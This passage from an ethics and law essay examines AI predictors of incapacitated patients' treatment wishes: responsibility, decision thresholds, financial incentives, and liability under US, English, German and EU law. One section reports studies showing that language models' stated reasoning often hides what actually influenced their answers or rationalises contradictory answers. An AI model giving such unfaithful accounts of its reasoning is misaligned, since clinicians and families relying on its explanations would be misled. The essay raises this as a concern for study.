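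Active responsibility concerns what people should have done before Mrs K was admitted. The developer may assume that clinicians will catch implausible predictions. The clinicians may assume that the developer tested the model on patients like her, and the hospital may assume that its ethics committee is watching. Each assumption is understandable, but together they could leave nobody checking. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish people who do not realise that a duty is theirs from people who know it but lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. Emily Moin, the intensive care doctor, gave Belanger an example that fits the second group, a doctor who has to see 24 critically ill patients in a day. A hospital can assign every check to a named person in advance, but that person also needs the time to do it. Nothing about how language models work prevents hospitals from arranging this, so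 they have less excuse for this gap in responsibility than for any other.

### Whether it would matter if nobody were to blame

Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, and others accept them but see no great cause for concern, as Friedman explains in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Tigard rejects the assumption that technology creates such a gap, an assumption shared by pessimists and those who hope to bridge it. A related view is that AI makes too many people responsible rather than too few. The table above gives this view some support, since each of the four parties could have done something differently. Königs thinks responsibility gaps may occur, but that we need not be too concerned about them.

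A comparison with human surrogates supports Königs's position. If the son had made the decision himself, honestly believing that his mother would refuse the ventilator, and had found the letter afterwards, hardly anyone would blame him. Relatives misjudge hypothetical treatment choices about a third of the time, so the present system presumably produces many wrong decisions for which nobody is to blame, and people accept that system. It would be odd to reject a predictor merely because it too would make mistakes for which nobody is to blame.

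This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every wrong decision needs a culprit. But we excuse the son partly because of what we know about him. He tried to work out what his mother wanted, he probably loved her, and he will have to live with the result. A company that sells a predictor needs other reasons to be careful. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that designers, operators and regulators who can regularly avoid blame will have less incentive to make a system safe, and that victims will be less likely to be compensated. The developer's carelessness could also affect every later patient, not just one.

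Some of the disagreement is about what blame is for. *Responsibility gaps and technology* argues that a key question, inherited from much older debates, is how much weight to give reactive attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. If blame matters because it gives the son someone he can rightly be angry at, he loses something when nobody is to blame, and he may look for a scapegoat. If its purpose is to prevent the next mistake, a hospital could investigate errors and compensate families without blaming anybody.

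Simpson and Müller, whose position Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare AI with bridges. We accept that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being culpable, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces risk overall, minimises the risk to each person and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that this assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet settled what reasonable care means for AI. Their reply is especially strong for algorithms that predict patients' treatment choices. Engineers can count collapsed bridges, but a hospital usually cannot tell how many patients died because a predictor wrongly indicated that they would refuse treatment, so it would have trouble showing that it had met any limit on failures.

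John Danaher goes furthest, arguing in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Certain choices are tragic, meaning that something of great moral importance is lost whichever option a person takes, and handing them to a machine could spare people the burden of having chosen. Surrogates carry such a burden. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* cites findings that a third of relatives who decided for patients in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who made end-of-life decisions. Mrs K's son might be less distressed if he could truthfully say that he did not decide.

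The son might also feel worse because the hospital went ahead over his objection. The 26 experienced surrogates in those interviews did not generally ask to be relieved of the decision. Several valued a predictor because they would feel less alone in making the decision, but the overwhelming majority wanted surrogates to control how a hospital uses it. Danaher's argument fits people who want to hand over the choice, and it would be reasonable to let them, but it gives no reason to take the choice from a son who wants to make it.

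### Keeping people responsible by rule

Earp and colleagues want hospitals to prevent a gap in responsibility by adopting rules ensuring that human surrogates, meaning both the medical team and the family, "ultimately remain responsible for treatment decisions". Starke, who helped build the Swiss predictor, similarly told Belanger that "AI will not absolve us from making difficult ethical decisions". The interviewed surrogates thought that because they are responsible for these decisions, they should also have the authority to make them.

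The rule is worth having because it excludes the version of Mrs K's case in which the predictor decides. But it can assign responsibility to people who have little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and she argues that the nearest human in an automated system may similarly absorb the blame, which protects the system and its makers. Her cases include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which operators and pilots had to cope with automated equipment whose behaviour they did not fully understand.

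A doctor who approves an algorithm's predictions could be blamed for errors she may have had no way to detect. Suppose she approves 100 predictions, each with an estimated 72% chance of being right. If the estimates are accurate for the group, 28 of the decisions will be wrong, and nothing in the patients' charts may distinguish those 28 from the others. A policy that makes her responsible for all 100 decisions would let the hospital treat 28 predictable failures of its system as failures of her judgment. The developer, who knew the error rate, and the managers, who chose to accept it, would receive less scrutiny.

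The son is no better off. If he accepts the prediction and then finds the letter, he may feel that he ended his mother's life because of a computer's prediction. If he rejects it and she spends months in a condition she dreaded, relatives can accuse him of ignoring the evidence. Earp and colleagues answer a related worry by noting that families and clinicians already disagree and have to give reasons, and that a family can choose not to consider the output. Both points are true, but a son who declines to look at a prediction has still made a choice that others may hold against him.

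Elish's account shows that a person should answer only for what she could have found out or changed, which does not make the rule wrong. The doctor should answer for the facts she entered and for telling the son where the figure came from, but not for a flaw in the training data that only the developer could have discovered. A rule that makes humans responsible therefore has to include people away from the bedside, such as the developer.

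The hospital also has to specify which human made the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* suggests a "soft" default, under which silence counts as agreement. Mrs K's son has been at the hospital for a week when a doctor proposes to stop the ventilator, and the son says nothing. The doctor takes his silence for agreement, while the son believes that the doctors have decided. If the letter turns up later, each can honestly say that the other was responsible. The hospital could avoid this by asking one person to state in the record, in her own words, why she accepted the prediction for this patient. "The predictor recommended it" should not be enough.

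### Who could explain the decision

That requirement concerns answerability, a person's obligation to give the reasons for a decision when asked. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci observe that this kind of responsibility, unlike culpability, is desirable because it lets people make sense of what they do and take part in ordinary relations with others.

If the son had stopped the ventilator himself, his aunt could ask him why. He might say that his mother pitied a neighbour who spent his last months on a machine. The aunt might object that his mother pitied the neighbour for being alone, and the son might realise that he had misunderstood her. Even if he did not change his mind, his aunt would know his reason and could decide whether it was good enough.

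A personalised predictor can produce what looks like a reason for a decision, such as John's 1990 email about a friend's father who had suffered a stroke. Earp and colleagues call the email a relevant but not decisive reason, to be weighed with everything else people know about John.

John's family can check that the email is genuine, but they can't check whether it influenced the prediction. The model might have predicted refusal because most men of John's age refuse, and then selected an email that fit. Researchers call a model's explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and plausible explanations are easy to find here because most people have written things over the years that would support either answer.

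In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether language models' stated reasoning was faithful to what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so a faithful account would have included the hint. The hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning only 25% of the time on average, and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

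*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin et al., 2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. It asked models questions such as whether X is larger than Y, and then whether Y is larger than X. Models sometimes gave the same answer to both and justified each with a reasonable-looking argument. The rate of such rationalisation was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

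The same model family did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other, which suggests that faithfulness depends heavily on the situation. The models are old, and neither test concerned medical preferences. A preference predictor is arguably closer to the situation with hints, since facts such as age or religion could influence its answer without appearing in its explanation. Developers would have to test for this directly. They could use the second method and ask both whether Mrs K would want the ventilator and whether she would refuse it.

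They could also rerun a predictor without the evidence it cites. If John's estimated chance of refusing drops from 72% to 45% without the email, the email mattered. If it drops only to 71%, the prediction came mostly from something else. This test is easy with a system that reads the patient's documents when someone asks a question. With a fine-tuned model, the email's influence is spread across the weights, so developers would have to retrain the model without it.

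Relatives, like models, can give explanations that don't reflect how they decided. A son who wants his mother to live may sincerely cite a remark of hers that had little to do with his decision. It would be unfair to hold a model to a standard of self-knowledge that relatives don't meet. But when the son gives a reason, he commits himself to it. If his aunt shows that it was mistaken, he has to reconsider, and if it is too late for that, he may owe her an apology. A model can revise its output when someone challenges it, but it doesn't owe anyone a reconsideration or an apology.

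The better solution is for a person to adopt the reason. If John's wife reads the email, judges that he meant it and agrees to stop treatment because of it, she is answerable for the decision. It then matters much less whether the email explains the model's output, because she has her own reasons for thinking the email is good evidence. This works only if the predictor points to something she can assess. If it gives her only a figure of 72%, her only reason to agree is that the model is usually right.

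Earp and colleagues might regard that as good enough. They cite London's argument that doctors often use treatments without fully knowing why they work, and that knowing whether a treatment works can matter more. But a doctor who prescribes such a drug can point to trials in which patients got better, while for a predictor she can point only to tests of how people answered hypothetical questions. The less those tests resemble Mrs K's situation, the weaker "it is usually right" becomes as a reason to stop her ventilator.

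Doctors seem to want an explanation along with the prediction. Teva Brender, a hospital doctor in San Francisco, told Belanger that he did not know whether it would help to learn that a "black-box algorithm" had predicted someone's grandmother would refuse resuscitation. He thought the output would have to be explainable. Earp and colleagues report that German anaesthetists and internists had similar worries in a study by Benzinger and colleagues, but also thought AI might save time and make ethical support more objective.

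### Who sets the threshold

A model cannot learn from data how certain a hospital should be that a patient would refuse a ventilator before stopping it. Someone has to choose that threshold by judging how much worse it is to stop a ventilator the patient would want than to continue one she would refuse. If wrongly stopping is judged twice as bad, the threshold is 67% and Mrs K's ventilator is stopped. If it is judged four times as bad, the threshold is 80% and her ventilator stays on. Two hospitals could therefore use the same software, get the same estimate and treat her in opposite ways because someone at each chose a different threshold.

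The developers of Matthias's lung cancer program made a choice of this kind. They made the program very unlikely to miss a cancer, which meant more false alarms, and Matthias agrees that false alarms are the less dangerous error. He offers this as a reason to excuse the programmer, but it also shows how much the programmer controlled. The programmer could not foresee which patients would get a false alarm, but he knew which kind of error the program would favour because he had decided it. The second premise of the responsibility-gap argument is false for the threshold, because somebody chooses it deliberately and can predict its effects.

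A hospital can change the threshold without retraining the predictor or changing its accuracy score, and the effects can be large. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients on ventilators have an estimated chance of refusal between 67% and 80%, with an average of 73%. If the hospital lowers its threshold from 80% to 67% and follows the predictor, it stops 200 more ventilators. If the estimates are accurate for the group, 146 of these patients would have refused the ventilator and 54 would have wanted it.

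The families of those 54 patients may never learn that there was a threshold. A screen that displays only "would refuse treatment" hides both the estimate and the rule that turned it into a recommendation. The message looks like a fact about the patient, but it partly reflects the hospital's opinion about which error is worse. Even a developer who reports whichever answer is more likely, without thinking about thresholds, has chosen one of 50%.

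A hospital could tell families both numbers and explain the threshold by saying, for example, "We recommend stopping above 67%, because our committee considers an unwanted death twice as bad as unwanted treatment." Many relatives would find this shocking, and some would say that their mother would have put the ratio much higher. If the predictor only advises, the son could then apply a ratio he thinks his mother would have accepted. The people who set the threshold should at least have to defend it in public if the predictor makes the decision, since it will apply to patients whose families cannot change it.

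### Who gains from the answer

The threshold also affects hospital finances. A hospital that receives a fixed sum for each admission loses money on every extra week of intensive care, while one that charges by the day may gain from it. If the 200 patients in the example would each have stayed another ten days at a cost of \$4,000 a day, the lower threshold saves the first hospital \$8 million. Reasonable people disagree about whether the ratio should be 2:1 or 4:1, and even managers acting in good faith can easily be persuaded by the argument that favors their budget.

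Some surrogates in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* worried that expensive care might be denied, and thought this more likely if relatives had no authority over how a hospital uses a predictor. Proponents have given them some reason to worry. In discussing whether a personalised predictor would be worth its cost, Earp and colleagues count prolonged hospital stays among the burdens of the present system. A shorter stay is a benefit if the patient would have refused to stay, but the hospital saves the same amount if the prediction was wrong, and the patient cannot complain.

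Developers have interests too. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who co-wrote the personalised proposal, declares in the 2026 paper by Earp and colleagues that he founded and owns Patient Preference Predictors, Inc. Journals should expect such declarations, and nothing in this one suggests that the argument is insincere. The paper concedes many difficulties and calls for testing before use. Still, the owner of such a company could profit if hospitals accepted predictors. It would be better if people without a financial stake designed the decisive tests, especially since the results can depend heavily on which scenarios they choose.

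Commercial interests also make explanations harder to get. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci note that technology companies usually avoid sharing data and engineering details, partly to prevent industrial espionage and partly to keep customers dependent on them. A hospital that buys a predictor from such a company may be unable to tell Mrs K's son how the model works, even if it wants to. Hospitals could refuse to buy a predictor unless the contract lets independent investigators examine the model and its training data after a suspected error.

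Relatives have interests of their own too. A son may stand to inherit his mother's house or be paying for her care. Earp and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the predictor could prompt surrogates to examine whether money or their own emotional needs are influencing them. That seems fair, provided hospitals accept the same scrutiny. Doctors often know something about a family's circumstances and can allow for them, but the son cannot find out what his mother's bed costs the hospital or who chose the threshold.

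*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* raises the possibility of an independent board to oversee how hospitals develop and introduce a predictor. To be of much use, the board would need to review the software, approve the threshold and any later change to it without the hospital's finance department taking part, and see the contract with the developer.

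## What the law says about who decides and who is liable

Mrs K's son can win damages for her death only if someone is legally liable, not just morally responsible. Existing statutes cover surrogates, negligence, defective products and personal data, although most of their drafters were not thinking of preference predictors. As of October 2026, no court appears to have ruled on such a tool. The rules are mostly settled, but applying them to a predictor requires interpretation, and a judge could interpret them differently.

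### Who may decide

Each US state has its own law on surrogates. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* is a model statute that states can adopt. Delaware adopted it first, in the Delaware General Assembly's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act (2023)* (2024), and Medical Futility Blog's *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act* (2025) reports that Utah was second.

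In Delaware, a patient can appoint an agent to decide for her. If she hasn't, the authority passes down a list that begins with anyone she has named informally, followed by her spouse and then her adult children and parents. Mrs K's son would qualify if she had no husband and had named nobody else. Agents and default surrogates must be "individuals", which means adults or emancipated minors. The statute uses a separate term, "person", that includes companies, so a company cannot fill either role. A court-appointed guardian need only be a "person", but software is not a legal entity of any kind, so a predictor cannot hold the authority. Nothing in the act allows a hospital to put one in the son's place.

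The Uniform Law Commission says it preferred a fixed list to letting doctors choose the surrogate because surrogates serve partly as a check on health professionals, and doctors might choose someone who agrees with them. A hospital that chose a predictor and set its threshold would have a similar power.

A Delaware patient could still give a predictor a large role. She may leave instructions about how others should make decisions for her, and she could presumably instruct her agent to consult a predictor or even follow it. The agent would keep the authority to decide but would have a duty to respect her instructions.

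In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* gives relatives no power to decide merely because they are relatives. An adult can grant someone a lasting power of attorney over her personal welfare, but the attorney must be an individual aged 18 or over. A trust corporation may manage her money but not her medical care. The attorney can refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the document expressly allows it.

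Mrs K appointed nobody, so Medical Protection's guidance for doctors, *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2020), suggests that the decision would probably fall to the doctor responsible for her ventilator. The doctor must consult the son if that is practicable and appropriate, but the son has no veto. If he disagrees with a plan to stop life-sustaining treatment, the hospital should go to court, according to the UK Supreme Court's 2018 judgment in *An NHS Trust v Y*. A predictor used in England would therefore mostly advise doctors. It could not replace the son, because he would not be the decision-maker.

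German law gives the decision to a representative, either someone the patient authorised or someone a court appoints. Spouses have had a temporary emergency power since 2023, but children have no such power, so Mrs K's son would need her authorisation or a court appointment. A court can appoint an association if no suitable individual is available, but the association has to assign the task to particular people. A court must approve a representative's decision to stop life-sustaining treatment, unless the representative and the doctor agree that the patient would want this.

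### Whether a prediction counts as evidence of her wishes

The three legal systems give a patient's presumed wishes different weight. The last two rows of the table are interpretation, since no court has considered the question.

| | Delaware | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of her presumed wishes | Decisive if known or reasonably ascertainable | One factor in her best interests | Decisive if the representative can establish them |
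| What the decision-maker looks for | Her goals, preferences and wishes | Her wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values likely to influence her | Concrete indications, such as earlier remarks, religious convictions and personal values |
| An estimate based on similar people | Possibly a clue | Possibly relevant, but not enough alone | Probably not enough |
| Her own message, found by software | Strong evidence | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |

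The Delaware act does not limit the evidence a surrogate may consider, so the son could treat a prediction as evidence of what his mother wanted. But the act doesn't specify how probable a wish must be before it counts as ascertained. In *Cruzan* (1990), the US Supreme Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence of an incapacitated patient's wishes before anyone stopped her life-sustaining treatment. A 72% estimate would hardly meet that standard. It would meet a "more likely than not" standard, although courts may be reluctant to decide a case on a statistic alone.

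Mrs K's letter to her sister is much stronger evidence. Under the act, a health-care instruction is a person's oral or written direction about her goals, preferences or wishes. Her letter, which asks for every day a breathing machine could give her, may well qualify. A prediction cannot, because she did not make it. Software that finds such a letter therefore has a stronger legal basis than software that estimates what she might have written. This supports Marchegiani's proposal to retrieve a patient's own words instead of predicting her choice.

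The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* leaves more room for inference. The decision-maker must consider the beliefs and values that "would be likely to influence" the patient's decision if she had capacity, and a predictor estimates these influences. But the Act forbids deciding a person's best interests merely on the basis of her age or appearance, or of a condition that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. A doctor who stopped Mrs K's ventilator only because most women of 78 would refuse it would probably break this rule. The doctor could still consider the estimate alongside the son's account and the prognosis.

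*Gegenstand und Form der Patientenverfügung* explains that in Germany, when no advance directive applies, the representative must establish the patient's treatment wishes or presumed will and decide on that basis. A prediction cannot be a directive, which the brochure *Patientenverfügung* from Baden-Württemberg's justice ministry defines as a written statement in which an adult consents to or refuses particular future treatments. A prediction could help only as evidence of the patient's presumed will, and the Civil Code requires that evidence to be concrete.

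Survey answers from other people do not seem to be concrete evidence about Mrs K. But German courts have counted a patient's life expectancy at his age among the individual clues to what he would want, so statistics are not wholly excluded. A population-based prediction differs from life expectancy because it describes what others would choose in the patient's situation, rather than the situation itself. A personalised predictor that cited Mrs K's own emails would have a better chance of counting as concrete evidence, but a court would probably give weight to the emails and ask what the prediction added.

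German courts also set strict standards of proof, particularly for remembered conversations. In *Beschluss vom 08.02.2017 Az XII ZB 604 15* (2017), the Federal Court of Justice (BGH) considered the case of a woman whose directive was ambiguous about tube feeding. The lower court thought she probably saw stopping the feeding as active euthanasia, which she rejected, and it could not establish a presumed will to stop. The BGH overturned that decision and sent the case back. Judges who disagree about what an ambiguous document shows might welcome an algorithm's numerical estimate, but they would still have to explain how it related to the individual patient.

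### Why clinicians might feel bound by a prediction

Blumenthal-Barby, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, fear that doctors would treat a predictor's output as legally decisive. They describe Ms P, who has been on a ventilator for almost a week and has brain damage and failing kidneys. Her family does not believe that dialysis would benefit her, but a personalised predictor suggests that she would want it. The argument goes as follows:

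1. Courts give priority to substituted judgment and turn to best interests only when they cannot find out what the patient would have wanted.
2. A successful predictor would appear to show what she wanted, even when nobody else could.
3. Clinicians and relatives would then feel obliged to follow it, and could no longer fall back on what seemed best for her.

The first premise fits the Delaware act well. The Uniform Law Commission explains that a surrogate should make "the decision the individual would have made if able", which many predictors also try to estimate. If the family knew nothing about Ms P's wishes, it could consider her best interests, including any signs of pain during treatment. A prediction might seem to take that option away. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues find this especially troubling because people often misjudge how they would feel in poor health. Someone may write repeatedly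 that she would rather die than live with a spinal cord injury, although many people with such injuries find life better than they expected. A predictor could accurately reproduce her mistake, and the law would then seem to require everyone to act on it.

The second premise is weaker in law than it may seem on a ward. A probability of 72% doesn't establish Ms P's wishes as a recent conversation might. Even if it did, Delaware law would direct the surrogate to follow those wishes and would not direct the hospital to follow the software. The argument is even weaker in England, because the patient's wishes are one factor among several.

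But the Delaware act gives doctors some power to judge whether a surrogate is doing his job. A doctor who reasonably determines that a surrogate is unwilling or unable to follow the patient's wishes may turn to the next person on the list. When the patient's children disagree, the doctor must follow the majority of those she reasonably believes are meeting their legal duties.

Suppose Mrs K also has a daughter, who wants to stop the ventilator. The children are evenly divided, and a predictor has no vote. But if the doctor concludes from the 72% estimate that the son is ignoring his mother's wishes, she might discount his view, which would make the daughter the majority. A prediction could therefore decide the dispute without any official authority. This would probably misuse the act, since one estimate is hardly reasonable grounds for thinking that the son is neglecting his duty, especially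 if he can explain why he disagrees. He could ask a court to stop the decision, but he might have only hours to do so.

### Who would be liable for a wrong prediction

Liability depends largely on whether the son agreed to stop the ventilator. If the predictor only advised him and he accepted its estimate, Delaware-style law shields him from civil and criminal liability for the decision, provided he made a good-faith effort to follow his mother's wishes. The Uniform Law Commission adds that the decision itself need not be reasonable. He would be equally protected if he had rejected the prediction in good faith and his mother had then spent months on a machine she dreaded.

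He would lose this protection if he had known about the letter and hidden it. If the letter counts as a health-care instruction, hiding it to frustrate her wishes is a separate wrong. The model act suggests damages of \$25,000 or the actual loss, whichever is greater, though each state can choose its own figure.

The doctor is also protected from liability if she follows a decision in good faith and reasonably believes that the person who made it had authority. But this immunity does not cover deficient treatment. If she entered an outdated prognosis and the son relied on the resulting estimate, he could sue her for malpractice. A court would normally ask whether she acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have. Nobody can yet say what that means for preference predictors, because there is no established practice for using them.

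Her position is much worse if the hospital stopped the ventilator over the son's objection. The immunity for following a decision covers decisions made by "another person", and a predictor is not a person. Doctors and hospitals must also comply with a surrogate's proper decision unless an exception applies, such as when the treatment would violate accepted medical standards. A contrary prediction is not an exception. Even a doctor with a valid reason to refuse generally has to keep the patient alive while she tries to arrange a transfer. For an intentional violation, the model act suggests damages of the greater of \$50,000 or the actual loss, on top of any malpractice claim.

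In England, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* protects a doctor who takes reasonable steps to check the patient's capacity and reasonably believes she is acting in the patient's best interests. It does not protect her from liability for negligence. A doctor who stopped the ventilator on the 72% estimate without consulting an available son would struggle to rely on this protection, because the act requires her to consult him. If she had consulted him and weighed the evidence carefully, a wrong prediction alone would probably not make her liable.

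A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence, and may be negligent itself. The son could argue that it bought a predictor without testing it on patients like his mother, or that its screens displayed "would refuse treatment" without showing the 72%. The minutes of the committee that chose the hospital's threshold might become evidence. They could help the hospital if they recorded a reasoned discussion of the two kinds of error, but would help the son if they mainly mentioned the cost of intensive care.

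Directive 2024/2853 will soon change the developer's position in the European Union. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and if the person dies, their heirs may be able to claim. This allows compensation in some cases where nobody is to blame, but it does not close the moral gap that worried Matthias.

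The son would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused his mother's death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. If the 72% was accurate for patients like Mrs K, the predictor may not have been defective, even though it was wrong about her. He would have a better case if the developer's model gave these patients a 72% chance of refusing when only 60% would refuse. If the hospital stops ventilators when the estimate is above 67%, an accurate estimate of 60% would have left his mother's ventilator on, so the error changed the decision. If the threshold were 50%, an accurate estimate would have led to the same decision, and the developer could argue that its error did not cause her death.

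The son would find it hard to obtain evidence about the model on his own. Under the directive, once he has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court must presume the product defective unless the developer proves otherwise. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the son shows that the defect or link is likely. The developer can rebut this presumption too.

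It may be unclear who the manufacturer of a personalised predictor is. A hospital that fine-tunes a general language model on a patient's emails might count as having substantially modified the product, which would make the hospital liable as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't apply in England, and courts in the United States disagree about when software counts as a product. An American family could instead sue the developer for negligence, but would have to show that the developer had been careless.

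### Whether a preference predictor is a regulated product

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. Congress exempted some software that helps health professionals make decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, sets out the four conditions a product must meet to be exempt. The guidance does not mention preference predictors, so the right-hand column is an interpretation.

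| Condition | How a predictor would probably fare |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces | It passes if it uses only records, surveys and text |
| It uses medical information | Health records pass, but emails and shopping history are doubtful unless accepted sources support their relevance |
| It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it | A discussion aid may pass, but a tool that settles disputes would not |
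| The professional can review the basis of its recommendations independently | This is difficult for a fine-tuned model, and a tool for urgent decisions fails |

A tool intended for families loses the exemption. According to the FDA, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers, and not to health professionals, is a device. A predictor could therefore be regulated if the son used it in an app at the bedside, even if the same model was exempt on the doctor's screen. If the developer intended it for doctors and a doctor told the son the result, it would probably still count as a professional tool. Under most proposals, relatives and clinicians would consult the predictor together, so developers would find it hard to avoid the rule for caregivers.

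Professional use raises problems too. The FDA tolerates a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate, but for Mrs K both continuing and stopping are options, so an instruction to stop would fit that policy badly. The agency also considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for a critical, urgent recommendation. A resuscitation predictor like the Swiss one would therefore probably fail if doctors consulted it during an emergency, but it might pass if they used it days earlier to discuss a do-not-resuscitate order.

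Developers could make the more basic argument that a predictor is not a device because it estimates what a patient wants and does not diagnose or treat disease. The FDA might reply that the estimate is meant to influence treatment. The question is unsettled. Losing the exemption would not ban the product, since the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements for some software, but it is unlikely to be very lenient with a tool that helps decide whether a ventilator stays on.

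The EU's AI Act imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses does not include predicting treatment preferences, so a predictor would most plausibly count as high-risk through the rules on medical devices. If it counts as a device and informs treatment decisions that could cause death, the current device rules put it in the highest risk class and require an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the AI Act.

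The developer would then have to design the predictor so that people could oversee it effectively. The overseers would need to understand its limits, watch for automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) and be able to disregard its output. The hospital would have to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. These duties don't make the overseer the patient's surrogate, and the hospital could give the task to a doctor. The AI Act also wouldn't entitle the son to an explanation of the decision, because its right to an explanation covers only listed high-risk uses, not systems that qualify as medical devices.

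None of these high-risk duties applies yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, so the later date is more likely to apply to a predictor.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. Stopping a ventilator clearly has such an effect. Because the predictor uses health data, a hospital that let it decide would need either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, along with safeguards. Permission to train a model on a patient's emails would probably not count as consent to let the model decide whether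 she lives. England's equivalent rules, which Parliament relaxed in 2025, still restrict fully automated decisions that use health data.

A doctor's signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By analogy, calculating the 72% could be an automated decision if the hospital's doctors nearly always act on such figures. A prediction that the son discusses and feels free to reject probably falls outside the rule.

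The GDPR does not protect the data of people who have died, so after his mother's death the son could not use her right of access to find out what the hospital's model had inferred about her, unless national law allowed it. Without such a law, the disclosure rules in the product liability directive might be his best way to get the evidence.

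## What a human surrogate does besides predict

Current law does not allow software to act as a surrogate, but legislators could change that, and some philosophers think they should. These philosophers start from the usual reason for asking relatives, which is that they know the patient. If a program could predict Mrs K's choice better than her son can, that reason would seem to favour the program.

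### The argument for replacing relatives

Hubbard and Greenblum (2020), in *Surrogates and Artificial Intelligence*, give the most forceful version. They discuss the "autonomy algorithm" that Lamanna and Byrne proposed. They would give it sole authority over the treatment of an adult who has lost capacity, if she appointed no surrogate, left no directive about the treatment and left enough data to reveal her values. Their argument has two premises:

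1. Relatives have the authority to decide because they are the people most likely to know what the patient would choose, and to act on it.
2. An algorithm will probably predict her choice better than they can, and it has no preferences of its own to confuse with hers.
3. So the algorithm should have the authority instead.

The first premise draws on Brudney, who wrote in 2009 that if a surrogate knows no more than anyone else, "there might not be sufficient reason to let her be the decision-maker".

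Hubbard and Greenblum infer that an algorithm with the right data could probably predict treatment preferences. They cite relatives' poor record at predicting treatment choices, and two studies of personality. In the first, an algorithm judged a person's personality from her Facebook "likes". It was more accurate than her friends once it had 70 likes, than her family once it had 150, and than her spouse once it had 300. The second study linked personality to end-of-life preferences among men with prostate cancer. More neurotic men were less inclined to want palliative care, and more agreeable men were less inclined to want life support.

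This inference gets weaker at each step. Suppose an algorithm's estimate of a trait correlates at 0.5 with the trait, and the trait correlates at 0.2 with wanting life support. If the likes carry no other relevant information, the estimate's correlation with wanting life support is $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$, which accounts for 1% of the variation in what people want. A man's wife may rate his agreeableness less accurately than the algorithm does and still know that he wants to die at home.

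Hubbard and Greenblum argue more convincingly that relatives are often in no state to represent someone else. Following the legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, they note that surrogates often misunderstand the patient's condition, that many suffer from depression or anxiety, and that they have trouble separating their own preferences from the patient's. They would still introduce the algorithm gradually. At first it would only contribute to decisions that families and doctors make together, and people could always opt out in advance.

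Even if the second premise is true, the conclusion follows only if predicting the patient's choice is a surrogate's whole job, or at least the part that justifies the surrogate's authority.

### Interpreting wishes and speaking up

Buchanan and Brock, whom Hubbard and Greenblum quote, observed that no directive can cover every contingency or be fully self-explanatory, so somebody has to interpret it. Spoken remarks need interpretation too. Suppose Mrs K once said that she never wanted to "end up on machines", after a friend had spent his last year on one. Her doctors now think that two more weeks on the ventilator would give her a fair chance of going home, and her first grandchild is due next month. Her son has to decide whether her remark applies to this situation.

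A defender of the algorithm could reply that this is just more prediction, since someone could enter the new prognosis and the pregnancy and get a new estimate. That may be right, but someone first has to realise that the grandchild matters. And if Mrs K never considered such a case, there may be no fact about which reading she would have endorsed. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten, whom Moore and colleagues quote, say that clinicians and surrogates struggle both to find out patients' values and to make them "action-guiding".

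A surrogate also does more than predict what the patient would choose. A son deciding for his mother might ask why her sedation is so heavy, notice that she grimaces when the nurses turn her, and insist on a second opinion, none of which a predictor does. Cordeiro and Kirjanenko, critics to whom Earp and colleagues reply, fear that doctors would become more paternalistic if they consulted a personalised predictor and excluded the people close to the patient.

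Some patients have particular reasons to want an advocate. According to *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, African Americans have an especially strong preference for having loved ones decide, and they also report more suspicion that health systems limit the treatments they can get. Patients who distrust a hospital are unlikely to feel better represented by software the hospital bought.

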